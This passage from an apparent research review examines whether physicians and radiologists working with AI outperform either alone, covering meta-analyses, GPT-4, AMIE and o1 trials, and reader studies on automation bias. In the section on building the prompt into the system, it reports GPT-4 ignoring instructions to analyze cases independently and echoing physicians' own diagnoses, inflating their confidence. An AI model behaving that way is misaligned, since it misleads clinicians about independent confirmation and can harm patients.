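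In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) later conducted a meta-analysis of generative AI, which creates text, images or code. They had AI agents search for studies, decide which ones qualified and extract the numbers. By 26 October 2026, the agents had collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 peer-reviewed papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Human-AI teams beat humans alone by 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) but fell short of the human or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52).

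The shortfall was calculated from only 171 comparisons. Unlike the 2024 review, this one included experiments that did not score the AI alone, which supplied the other 1,784 comparisons. The experiments that scored the AI alone may also differ from the rest in other ways.

The new result suggests that the near-zero averages of 2022 and 2023 did not mark a lasting improvement. It doesn't show that the problem has worsened, because the confidence intervals around −0.23 and −0.35 overlap a great deal. The AI agents may also have made mistakes. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. Because peer review takes time, most of the experiments probably used models well behind the best ones of late 2026.

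### Dividing the work

Teams may do better when the person and the AI do not both judge the same thing. Only three experiments in the 2024 review divided the work in advance, and Vaccaro and colleagues describe all three in their supplement:

- Physical therapists gave an AI feedback on its analysis of a patient, and the AI then made the assessment. This was 93% accurate, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone.
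- An AI classified the images on which it expected to do better than a person and passed the rest to people. Together they were 84% accurate, compared with 67% for people and 75% for the AI.
- An AI drafted summaries for people to edit. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, which was better than the AI's 4.7 but worse than the 5.8 that people achieved by writing their own.

The average effect was +0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so these experiments are weak evidence by themselves. *AutoAnalysis* found a similar pattern in its larger collection, where teams that divided the work did better relative to the better partner (p = 0.031). That analysis was exploratory and tested many characteristics of the experiments, so the finding could be due to chance. Researchers may also tend to divide the work on tasks that split easily.

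### Learning when to trust the AI

In the 2024 review, telling people how confident the AI was or explaining its answers did not significantly change how teams performed compared with the better of the human or AI alone. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that this may be because people had little chance to learn how to use this information. They recorded how each experiment in the review's 74 papers worked. In a typical experiment, people judged about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice beforehand, and never found out which answers were right. All 370 comparisons came from artificial settings rather than routine practice.

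Ten of the papers included conditions with outcome feedback, in which participants learned the right answer, usually after every case. Berger and colleagues estimate that teams with feedback beat the better partner by 0.12, while teams without it fell short by 0.17. The 95% credible intervals, a Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals, run from −0.28 to 0.34 with feedback and from −0.37 to 0.00 without it. The estimated difference is 0.34, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.69.

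The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers. The estimates were +0.30 with feedback (−0.18 to 0.48) and −0.31 without it (−0.48 to −0.11). Explanations are plausibly more useful to people who can find out whether the answer was right. But the positive estimate comes from only 24 comparisons, and its interval includes zero.

None of the studies randomly assigned which participants received feedback, so the studies that offered it may have differed in other ways, such as having tasks that were easier to learn. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis 12 times, adding a different characteristic from the original review each time, and the direction of the result never changed. They still describe the result as correlational and call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

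In three studies with data on individual cases, Berger and colleagues found that participants learned to follow the AI when it was better than they were, provided they had useful information about its performance. Learning this would bring the team's score closer to the AI's, but to beat the AI, people would also have to learn which of its answers to reject.

Feedback after every case would be hard to provide in a hospital, where the correct diagnosis may not be known for weeks, if ever. Berger and colleagues note that delayed or unreliable feedback makes learning harder.

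### Reviews of medical studies

Medical studies show a similar pattern, although far fewer have been pooled in analyses that include the AI's performance alone. In *Human-AI teaming in healthcare: 1 + 1 > 2?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyzed 52 studies in clinical settings and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that teams rarely achieve full complementarity.

Clinicians benefited more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they judged the case first. This fits Campagner and colleagues' seven studies, in which clinicians who had already committed to an answer often stuck to it. Junior clinicians benefited more than senior ones, as one would expect if they started out less accurate.

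Language models have a much smaller literature. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched for studies up to 28 June 2025 and found ten peer-reviewed ones that qualified. They could pool only two or three studies for any one outcome:

| Outcome | Studies | Clinicians with a language model, compared with clinicians alone | 95% confidence interval |
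|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic or interpretation accuracy | 2 | 1.59 times as high | 0.08 to 32.74 times |
| Combined diagnosis and management score | 2 | 4.88 points higher | 0.65 to 9.12 points |
| Time taken | 3 | 0.4 minutes longer | 4.18 minutes shorter to 4.97 longer |

The 4.88-point gain in accuracy is statistically significant, but Wang and colleagues would expect a new study's result to fall anywhere from about −32 to +41 points, a range so wide that the accuracy result is practically uninformative. Documentation quality improved, but factual error rates were still about 26% to 36%.

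Wang and colleagues' abstract reports only that teams did not always outperform the AI in studies that also tested it alone. It does not give the number of these studies or a pooled result, so the abstract does not show how often teams failed to outperform the AI. The individual physician trials are more informative on this point.

Medical researchers often leave out the AI-alone condition. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025, 67 of which compared clinicians' diagnostic performance with and without AI. Only 36 of those 67 also reported how the AI performed alone.

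About 86% of the 140 studies reported positive results, but "positive" generally meant better than human-only practice, and the outcomes included efficiency and user acceptance as well as accuracy. Strong and colleagues warn against treating the figure as an estimate of how well collaboration works.

Meta-analyses of particular medical tasks often have the same limitation. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* reported that AI assistance raised pooled sensitivity from 73% to 87%, while specificity stayed about the same. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pooled 23 studies and reported that sensitivity rose from 66% to 79% and specificity from 82% to 87%, although the overall difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. Both compare AI-assisted physicians only with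 unassisted physicians, not with AI alone.

Even a review that covers clinicians alone, AI alone, and clinicians with AI may not allow a fair comparison. *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions* pooled ten sets of results for clinicians using dermoscopy, a technique for examining the skin under magnification, and six for AI alone, but it had only one study of clinicians with AI. In that study, dermatologists using AI found every cancer and correctly cleared 84% of the harmless lesions. In the pooled results, AI alone found 76% of cancers and correctly cleared 86% of harmless lesions. Some of the difference in cancer detection could come from the AI systems and lesions in that one study rather than from the dermatologists.

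## Trials of physicians using language models

Since late 2023, researchers have run trials in which they give physicians written cases, let some of them consult a language model, and also score the model alone. Most of these trials used GPT-4 or models of about the same age, so their scores are outdated as a measure of what AI can do. The trials still help explain how physicians use advice that is often better than their own first answer.

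### GPT-4 and diagnosis

Goh and colleagues ran their trial in December 2023 with 50 physicians, of whom 26 were attendings and 24 were residents still in training. Half could use GPT-4, and everyone had an hour for up to six case vignettes. The vignettes came from a collection that other researchers had used in the 1990s to evaluate diagnostic software. The cases had never been released publicly, so they could not have been in GPT-4's training data.

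Physicians could earn up to 12 points per case for listing findings for and against their three possible diagnoses, but only 2 for the final diagnosis. A doctor who recognized the disease at once but gave brief reasons would therefore lose points, while a language model can easily write out reasons for everything. Part of GPT-4's lead may reflect more complete answers rather than better diagnoses.

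A physician on the research team produced the AI-alone answers by giving GPT-4 the researchers' own prompt with each vignette and its questions, three times per case. Graders marked these 18 answers alongside the physicians' answers without knowing which were which.

GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the control group of physicians who did not have it, after adjustment for differences between cases and physicians. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 2 to 30 points, because it is based on only six cases. The median scores of GPT-4 alone and of the physicians who did have it, 92% and 76%, also happen to be 16 points apart, but Goh and colleagues give no confidence interval for that comparison.

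The physicians typed their own questions, so they may not have seen the GPT-4 answers that scored 92%. They received no training in prompting, and only 8 of the 50 used ChatGPT every week. Researchers would have to show physicians those same answers to find out whether a physician's review makes the answers worse.

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Clinical Reasoning*, Healy and colleagues repeated the experiment in the UK with 22 physicians. Each physician worked through four vignettes, two with access to a language model and two without. Comparing physicians with themselves makes a small study more sensitive. Access to the model improved their scores from 66.3% to 73.7%, but this was still 21.3 points below the AI alone, which implies that the AI scored about 95%.

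Physicians put only 30% of the case questions directly to the model, according to the logs, which may explain their result. If they scored 95% on those questions and 66.3% on the rest, their overall score would be about 75%, close to the 73.7% they achieved. The match could be a coincidence, because an answer to one question can help with another, and physicians may have asked about the questions they found hardest. Still, they could have achieved this score without rejecting much good advice, since they may mostly not have asked for it.

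### Treatment decisions

Physicians using GPT-4 came much closer to the AI's performance in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2025), a trial of treatment decisions. The researchers gave 92 physicians five vignettes about managing a patient's care rather than diagnosis. In one, a 72-year-old develops an irregular heartbeat after gallbladder surgery, and the physician must decide on tests, blood thinners and follow-up. The physicians received each case in stages and could not change earlier answers.

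Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0%, compared with 35.7% for those without it and 43.7% for GPT-4 alone. Expert panels had assigned points to every reasonable action they could think of, and nobody was expected to list them all, so the low scores do not mean that everyone gave bad care.

The adjusted gain from using GPT-4 was 6.5 points, with an interval from 2.7 to 10.2, so GPT-4 almost certainly raised scores. It is less clear whether it improved decisions by that much. Wrong answers were not penalized, so writing more could only raise a score, and adjusting for the length of the answers reduced the gain to 3.7 points. One of the researchers also rated the answers for potential harm without knowing who wrote them and found little difference between the groups.

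The comparison between the team and GPT-4 alone is much less certain. The researchers again wrote the prompt and ran it five times per case, but 25 answers are too few for a precise estimate. The interval for the difference runs from 9 points in GPT-4's favor to 7 points in the team's. This is compatible with complementarity, but also with human involvement lowering scores by as much as having GPT-4 raised them.

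GPT-4 alone didn't clearly outscore the control group in this trial either (the difference was 7.3 points, with an interval from −0.7 to 15.4). Physicians who ignored GPT-4 therefore stood to lose fewer points than in the diagnosis trial.

### Difficult published cases

Poor prompting is a weaker explanation for the results of *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025). The study tested AMIE, a medical language model that Google built on PaLM 2, with 20 internal medicine physicians and 302 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The journal publishes these cases as diagnostic puzzles, and they are much harder to diagnose than a typical patient's. The main score was how often a list of up to ten diagnoses included the right one.

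Two physicians read each case, and each first listed possible diagnoses without help. One then revised their list using internet searches and medical references, while the other could also use AMIE.

The abstract gives three figures for physicians without AMIE: 33.6%, 36.1% and 44.4%. The paper's counts of how many lists gained or lost the right diagnosis show where each belongs:

| | Before help | After help |
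|---|---|---|
| Physicians assigned to search | 36.1% | 44.4% |
| Physicians assigned to AMIE | 31.1% | 51.7% |
| Both groups combined | 33.6% | – |
| AMIE alone | 59.1% | – |

The fairest figure for physicians without AI is 44.4%, since doctors can normally look things up. By that measure, AMIE's lead was about 15 points. The abstract instead compares AMIE with "unassisted clinicians", which gives a lead of 25 points. The physicians assigned to AMIE also had a lower starting score than the others, so comparing only the final scores may understate how much AMIE helped them.

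The physicians did not have to write a good prompt. According to the preprint by McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2023), the chat window already contained the case text, and the researchers suggested starting with a request for the ten most likely diagnoses. The AI-alone prompt was much the same, with an added request for variety. The physicians would probably have scored close to 59% by simply copying AMIE's first answer.

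The physicians who had help from AMIE did not always adopt its correct diagnoses. AMIE alone had the right diagnosis in 177 cases, while the physicians assigned to it had it in 94 before they got help, so AMIE had the answer in at least 83 cases where they did not. The physicians added the right diagnosis in 73 cases, so they missed at least ten chances to do so, and probably many more, because AMIE would have missed some of the 94 cases that they got right. They also dropped a correct diagnosis from their list in 11 cases.

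Physicians could see the images and tables of test results, while AMIE received only the main text. Such extra information should help even a weaker judge improve on a stronger one's answers, but physicians working with AMIE still did worse than AMIE alone.

The advantage was smaller for the diagnosis at the top of the list. AMIE alone got it right 29.2% of the time, physicians with AMIE 25.2%, and physicians with search 24.3%. AMIE helped physicians think of more possibilities but barely helped them choose the right one. Some of the cases may have been in AMIE's training data. On 56 cases with no such overlap, the gap between AMIE alone and physicians using it shrank to 3 points for the full list but grew to 11 points for the top diagnosis. These opposite changes mostly reflect the noise in such a small sample.

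### How much of the AI's lead reaches the team

The trials can be compared by how much of the gap between unaided physicians and the AI alone is closed when physicians use the AI. If physicians score 60 without the AI and 70 with it, and the AI alone scores 80, the team has closed half of the gap.

| Trial | Human alone | Team | AI alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (2024), diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
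| Healy and colleagues, diagnosis | 66.3% | 73.7% | about 95% | 26% |
| McDuff and colleagues, diagnosis | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 50% |
| Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025), treatment | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |

These shares are rough, especially the last, which divides one small difference by another. Among the diagnosis trials, the team closed most of the gap where the case was already loaded and the first question written. This fits the idea that physicians lose much of the benefit before they see the AI's best answer.

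But there is evidence against the simplest version of this idea, that physicians told GPT-4 too little about the case. Siden, Kerman and colleagues (2025) analyzed the chat logs from both GPT-4 trials in the table, covering 253 completed cases, in *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots*. Some physicians pasted in the whole vignette, some pasted parts of it, some summarized it, and some typed short queries like those for a search engine. The researchers expected physicians who pasted in everything to score highest, but none of the four approaches was associated with higher scores.

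This comparison is limited because the physicians chose their own approach, and those who pasted in the whole case may have done so because they were stuck. Siden and colleagues also couldn't reliably classify the instructions that physicians gave along with the case, so the wording of the prompt could still matter. Even so, a physician who pastes in the whole case and its questions gives the AI the same facts it has when working alone. If these physicians still score no higher than the others, some of the loss probably happens after the AI answers.

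Siden and colleagues also interviewed 22 physicians, who gave some clues about why. Physicians often used short queries when they already had a clear answer in mind and wanted only a missing detail. One said they did not want to "have a computer give me a diagnosis initially". Another wrote summaries because pasting in the case felt like outsourcing their thinking. These attitudes are reasonable for a doctor, but they limit the AI to improving an answer the doctor has already chosen.

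*Augmentation or erosion?* lists this early commitment among the untested explanations for the 2024 result, along with ineffective prompting and physicians dismissing correct suggestions. The missed diagnoses in the AMIE trial are fairly direct evidence that physicians dismiss or overlook correct suggestions, but don't show why.

In interviews, physicians generally disliked GPT-4's answers to the treatment cases, finding them too broad or insensitive to the patient's circumstances. On each case, two to five physicians didn't use it at all. Yet the treatment trial was the one in which GPT-4 clearly helped. Goh, Gallo and colleagues suggest that consulting it may have made physicians slow down and think about the patient, since they spent about two minutes longer on each case. The gain remained after adjusting for time, but a better test of this explanation would include a group that pauses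 to reflect without any AI.

### Building the prompt into the system

Several researchers from the GPT-4 trials then tried to fix the problem by changing the software. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave GPT-4 a long set of standing instructions, so physicians only had to paste in the case. The system produced its own analysis and a table comparing its diagnoses with the physician's, including where they disagreed and a critique of each diagnosis. The trial used the same six vignettes and scoring scheme as the 2024 trial, with 70 new physicians.

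The researchers also varied when physicians used the AI. In one group, 27 physicians saw the AI's analysis before answering. In the other, 43 physicians answered first, pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and could then revise them.

Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82% after seeing it and revising. The baseline without AI was 75%, taken from the second group's initial answers. That group's 7-point gain therefore includes any improvement they would have made just by looking at the case again. The first group's 10-point gain isn't affected by this, because it compares two randomly assigned groups of physicians.

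The paper gives the AI-alone score as 90% in the abstract and 87% in the results, with a median of 89.5%. Depending on which figure is used, the AI-first group closed between two thirds and five sixths of the gap, far more than in the 2024 trial. Neither group differed significantly from the AI alone, but the comparison used only 30 AI answers and could easily have missed a difference of a few points. The AI's score may also be a little too low, because the system suggested seven next steps without ranking them and the graders counted only the first three.

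The new design probably accounts for much of the improvement, since GPT-4's own score was about the same in both trials. But the physicians also differed, as about 39% used generative AI every week, compared with 16% in the 2024 trial. Those who volunteered a year later may also have been more willing to follow AI advice.

Compared with answering first, seeing the AI's analysis first had no clear effect on the total score but raised the score for the final diagnosis and next steps by about 9 points (interval 1 to 16). Researchers often worry that people who see advice first will stay too close to it (anchoring). Staying close raises scores when the advice is better than what most physicians would have written, but it would lower them on cases where the AI is wrong. Even in this trial, after physicians who answered first saw the AI's analysis, their scores on these decisions fell in 8% of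 cases and rose in 36%.

GPT-4 also anchored on the physicians' answers. Its standing instructions were to analyze the case independently before considering those answers, but Everett and colleagues noticed that it often did not. They checked 58 encounters from two of the vignettes. GPT-4's supposedly independent analysis included all three of a physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, compared with 3% when it had not.

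This makes the AI a worse second opinion, which is hard for the doctor to notice. A doctor who proposes three diagnoses and finds all three in the AI's analysis will naturally feel more confident, but the agreement is weak evidence that they are correct if the AI copied them. In nearly all cases, the physicians in this trial said seeing the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence. A simple solution is for the software to produce and store its analysis before it receives the doctor's answer.

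Hospitals could go further and have an AI write the whole plan for a physician to approve or edit. None of the trials described here tests that arrangement. The closest is Everett and colleagues' AI-first group, in which physicians began with the AI's analysis but still wrote their own answers. Physicians who only reviewed the AI's plan might score closer to the AI because they would leave out fewer of its good suggestions. They might also miss more of its mistakes, and an average score on six vignettes would be a poor measure of that risk.

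### Training physicians to use AI

Goh and colleagues had suggested training as another remedy. A trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, gave physicians 20 hours of instruction in using AI, including how to recognize its errors. According to LUMS, the Lahore university whose researchers led the trial, the final analysis included 58 physicians. Those who could use GPT-4o, a 2024 successor to GPT-4, scored 71%, and those with only conventional online resources scored 43%.

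This 28-point gain is much larger than those in the American and British trials, but the trial does not show that training caused the difference. The researchers trained all the physicians before randomly choosing who could use GPT-4o, so the gain measures the value of GPT-4o to trained physicians. The physicians also started from a much lower score than those in the American trials, which left more room for improvement. Measuring the effect of training would require giving GPT-4o to both trained and untrained physicians.

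GPT-4o alone still outscored the trained physicians who used it. The physicians did better in 31% of cases, which the researchers report involved warning signs and details of context. Scores on written cases are noisy, so physicians would beat a better AI on some cases by luck alone, which makes the type of case more interesting than the percentage. If physicians really do better when there are warning signs, a hospital could use those signs to decide which cases need their judgment, provided that someone can recognize such cases before knowing the answer.

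Training also did not fully protect physicians from bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course worked through six vignettes and could consult GPT-4o. The researchers inserted serious errors into one group's advice. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the physicians consulted it, and that those who received the flawed advice scored significantly lower. Untrained physicians might have done even worse.

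*Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence* found that general practitioners and internists scored higher on a test after a course on using AI than before it. The participants were volunteers, and only those who finished both tests were included, so they were probably more interested in AI than most doctors. Part of the rise could also come from practice with this kind of test.

### When the AI is no better than the doctor

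In all of these trials, the AI alone scored at least as high as the physicians. A trial of Prof. Valmed, a medical language model that received European clearance in March 2025, provides a contrast. Johannes Knitza and colleagues gave three published rheumatology cases to 82 physicians in Germany and Norway, only about a quarter of whom were rheumatologists (MedPage Today, *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?*, 2026).

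Physicians using Prof. Valmed chose the right diagnosis 33.3% of the time, compared with 35.0% for physicians without it and 33.3% for Prof. Valmed alone. On the three cases tested, the AI alone was therefore no more accurate than physicians with or without it, but three cases are far too few to estimate its general accuracy.

Physicians who used Prof. Valmed were right 22% of the time before consulting it and improved by 11 points afterward. The control group, which used searches and other ordinary resources, ended up slightly more accurate, so the physicians might have gained just as much without AI. The main benefit was speed. Physicians averaged 94 seconds per case with Prof. Valmed and 206 seconds without it.

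The physicians' confidence in their diagnoses rose from 39% to 57%, well above their accuracy. Knitza and colleagues found signs of substantial over-reliance on the AI and little under-reliance, the reverse of what seems to have happened in the AMIE trial. A team can match the AI because its members combine their judgments well or because the doctor mostly copies the AI, and the team's score alone doesn't show which happened. A team that copies scores well when the AI is excellent, but in this trial copying produced faster, more confident answers that were wrong two thirds of the time.

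### Studies without a team

Most studies of newer models compare physicians with the AI alone and don't test the two together. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in *Nature Medicine*, collects several of them. They include a study in *Science* by Brodeur and colleagues (2026) of o1, a model that OpenAI designed to reason at length before answering; three Google studies of later versions of AMIE and its simulated consultations; and a study by Ferber and colleagues (2026) of AI in a simulated emergency department.

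| Study | What physicians and AI did | Physicians | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brodeur and colleagues | Diagnostic vignettes | 74% | 97% |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Treatment vignettes | 34% | 89% |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Diagnosis at triage, 76 real emergency cases | 55.3% | 67.1% |
| AMIE, 2025 | Text chats with patient actors, right diagnosis in top three | 76% | 90% |
| AMIE with images, 2026 | The same, with skin photos, heart tracings and documents | 68% | 80% |
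| AMIE for follow-up care, 2026 | Appropriate treatment plan at first visit | 72% | 95% |
| Ferber and colleagues | Diagnosis from simulated hospital records | 78.1% | 87.8% |

These studies address a common objection to the vignette trials, that clinicians had already collected and organized the facts. In the AMIE consultations, the AI had to ask patient actors for information. In Ferber and colleagues' simulation, the AI had to request examinations and tests, and it requested 53.5% of the relevant procedures, compared with 38.3% for physicians. Brodeur and colleagues used real emergency cases, though the model and the physicians worked only from text. In Microsoft's 2025 evaluation, the MAI-DxO system also chose its own questions and tests.

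In the AMIE studies, physicians had to communicate with patients by typing in a chat window, which is not how most of them practice. They could not physically examine patients or observe nonverbal cues. The AI's lead over a doctor in an ordinary clinic could therefore be smaller.

These studies can show how large the AI's lead is, and therefore how much a team could lose, but not what would happen if a physician had the final say over the AI's answer. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), the preprint of the *Science* study, gives an idea of how quickly that lead grew. On 70 of the *New England Journal of Medicine* cases, an early version of o1 gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it 88.6% of the time, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4. JMIR's report on the study calls for prospective trials of how to use such models safely in clinical work.

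The physicians' scores of 74% and 34% in Brodeur and colleagues' vignettes match the median scores of the control groups in the two GPT-4 trials, and appear to come from them. If so, o1 scored 89% on the same cases as the treatment trial, where physicians with GPT-4 and GPT-4 alone both scored about 43%. The GPT-4 result, which looked like a success for teamwork, does not show that physicians using o1 would match o1 alone, because they would have far more room to make its answers worse.

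The AI scores 97% on the six diagnostic vignettes, so even a perfect physician could add only three percentage points. A new trial with those cases could therefore detect harm from human involvement but hardly any benefit.

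## Experiments with radiologists reading alongside AI

An AI that reads images needs no prompt, so a radiologist can see exactly the output that researchers score as "AI alone". Physicians in the chatbot trials may have fallen short of the AI partly because they never saw its best answer, but that explanation doesn't apply to radiologists.

### How a reader study works

In a reader study, several radiologists interpret the same past images under different conditions, such as with and without AI. Researchers compare each reading with a reference standard, which may be a biopsy result or the combined opinion of several experts. Often each radiologist reads every image twice, with a gap of a few weeks (a "washout") so that they forget their first answer. Researchers can then compare the same radiologist's two readings of the same image, so differences in radiologists' skill or image difficulty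 can't explain the result.

Researchers can also control what information the radiologist sees. A cloudy patch on a chest X-ray could be fluid, pus or blood, and a persistent cough makes pus from pneumonia more likely. Adding the patient's history and the AI's output separately lets researchers measure what each contributes.

Many of these studies report the area under the curve, or AUC, which doesn't require choosing a cut-off. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect reader gets 1.

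### Showing AI predictions to 227 radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first circulated in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 Stanford patients. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 model trained on about 224,000 X-rays. It gives a probability for each of several conditions from the image alone.

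Radiologists read cases in four conditions: the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's history, or with both. Most saw different cases in each condition. Another 33 read the same 60 cases in all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart, and 35 read 50 cases first without the AI and then with it. The three designs have different weaknesses, so their similar results are reassuring.

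The reference standard was the average judgment of five experienced chest radiologists, so "accuracy" here means agreement with experts, who could be wrong. The experts had seen the patients' histories, which if anything put the AI at a disadvantage.

The AI had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined its predictions with the radiologists' unaided judgments reached 0.88, so those judgments contained information that the AI's predictions lacked. But showing radiologists the predictions did not significantly improve their accuracy on average, while giving them the patient's history reduced their average error by 4%.

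When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their own probability estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's. This helped when the AI confidently predicted that a condition was absent and hurt when its prediction was uncertain, and the two effects roughly canceled out.

### How radiologists combined the AI's view with their own

Information that a person uses correctly can't make their decisions worse on average, so the radiologists must have been making some kind of mistake. Agarwal and colleagues looked for it with a model of how people update their beliefs:

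log(final odds) = b × log(LR) + d × log(own odds)

"Own odds" are the radiologist's odds that the condition is present before seeing the AI's output. LR, the likelihood ratio, measures the strength of the AI's evidence. It is how many times more often the AI gives this output for patients with the condition than for patients without it. A radiologist who updates perfectly has b = d = 1 and calculates LR among cases that looked the same to them, so that they count only what the AI adds to their own reading.

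The version that best fit the data had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence far less weight than their own. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, a form of algorithm aversion. In this version, radiologists also treated the AI's evidence as independent of theirs, even though both came from the same X-ray. This is the correlation neglect that Amin and colleagues study theoretically.

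Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition, the radiologist thinks this patient has a 40% chance of it, and the AI predicts 30%. Because 30% is above the usual 10%, the AI's output looks like evidence for the condition, with an LR of about 3.9. If the two judgments were independent, the right answer would be about 72%. But if the radiologist's suspicion came entirely from features the AI had already taken into account, the right answer would be the AI's 30%. With the fitted values of b and d, the radiologist ends up at about 50%, so a prediction that should have lowered their estimate raises it.

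In this example, giving the AI too little weight limits the harm, since full weight would have moved the radiologist's estimate to 72%. Underweighting alone can't make decisions worse, because the estimate still moves in the right direction, though not far enough. The harm must come from double-counting the evidence that the radiologist and the AI share.

The data fit this account fairly well. In 22.5% of assessments, the model predicted that double-counting would push radiologists in the wrong direction, and seeing the AI's output did increase their error. In another 25.1%, it predicted that they would move in the right direction but not far enough, and their error fell. For the rest, the model made no clear prediction, and their error rose slightly. The average of the three changes, weighted by their shares, is very close to zero, which matches the average effect.

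Agarwal and colleagues also considered whether fear of lawsuits might make radiologists willing to raise a probability but not lower it. That can't be the whole explanation, because radiologists did lower their probabilities when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and they improved most clearly in those cases.

The model was not part of the study's preregistered plan, so it deserves less confidence than the average effects. It also describes only the radiologists' answers, so we can't infer from it what they were thinking.

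### Assigning each case to one reader

If radiologists combine the evidence badly, a hospital might do better by assigning each case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with AI. Agarwal and colleagues calculated which option was best for each possible AI prediction of airspace opacity, the cloudy patches described above. They counted the radiologist's time as $10 per case.

When the AI was confident that the condition was absent, radiologists did better with its help, but the AI alone did better still. When the AI was unsure, radiologists outperformed it, and by a wider margin if they hadn't seen its prediction. The best policy therefore assigned most cases to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone. If a missed diagnosis cost less than about $100, the AI would decide almost every case. If it cost a great deal, radiologists would read about half of cases, usually without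 the AI.

This result was calculated from the experiment's data and was not tested in a clinic. Radiologists might behave differently if they knew they were receiving only the cases that were difficult for the AI. The policy also handles one condition at a time, whereas a real X-ray may show several.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested ways of combining human and AI judgments, though its participants were members of the public checking facts, not radiologists. GPT-4o alone classified 73.3% of statements correctly, and people who could see its estimates classified 73.5% correctly. The researchers predicted that the best policy would be to let the AI decide when it was confident and pass the other statements, with its estimate, to a person. In a second experiment, this policy was 74.9% accurate, close to the predicted 75.1%. Hiding the AI's estimate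 from the person made almost no difference, so nearly all of the benefit came from dividing the statements between the AI and people.

The study's August 2026 version estimates results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a much better model with web access. The best policy would still send 13.9% of statements to people, but it would be only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone, compared with 2.3 points for GPT-4o. If people decided every statement with the AI's help, they would be 3.4 points less accurate than the AI alone. These estimates assume that people would respond to GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence as they did to GPT-4o's.

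### Which radiologists benefit

An average effect of zero could mean that AI made little difference to anyone, or that it helped some radiologists and harmed others. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, examined 140 of the same radiologists on 15 findings. They measured error as the difference, on a 0–100 scale, between the radiologist's probability and the experts'. Without AI, radiologists had average errors between 6 and 14 points. The effect of AI ranged from increasing a radiologist's error by 1.3 points to reducing it by 1.4 points.

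Whether taken separately or together, years of experience, specialization in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict which radiologists would benefit from AI assistance. Unaided skill was not a reliable predictor either.

This last result conflicts with the common idea that AI helps the weakest readers most. Yu and colleagues show how a study can produce that pattern by accident. A radiologist who is unlucky on the unaided readings will look unskilled, and will then appear to improve with AI because the bad luck ends. When Yu and colleagues used the same cases to measure skill and improvement, they found a strong association between the two. When they used separate cases, the association was no longer statistically significant. This error doesn't affect comparisons between junior and senior doctors, since seniority isn't measured from the same readings.

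Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalyzed the data with all 227 radiologists and added a measure of self-knowledge, the gap between a radiologist's average confidence and actual accuracy. Among equally accurate radiologists, those with a smaller gap gained more from AI. A gap one standard deviation smaller was associated with an extra gain of 0.49 percentage points in accuracy, almost as much as the average gain of 0.52 across the 15 findings. Among radiologists with equal self-knowledge, the less accurate ones gained more. It makes sense that people who know when they are likely to be wrong would use advice better, but the evidence is somewhat fragile because neither association was significant in a subsample intended to match the 140 radiologists in the earlier analysis.

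### When the AI is wrong

The AI's mistakes were a better predictor of how much radiologists benefited from using it. Yu and colleagues found that radiologists gained less, or lost more, when the AI's prediction was further from the experts' judgment. This held for all findings combined and for half of them individually.

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested the effect of errors more directly in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI, but the researchers had chosen them. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

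| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

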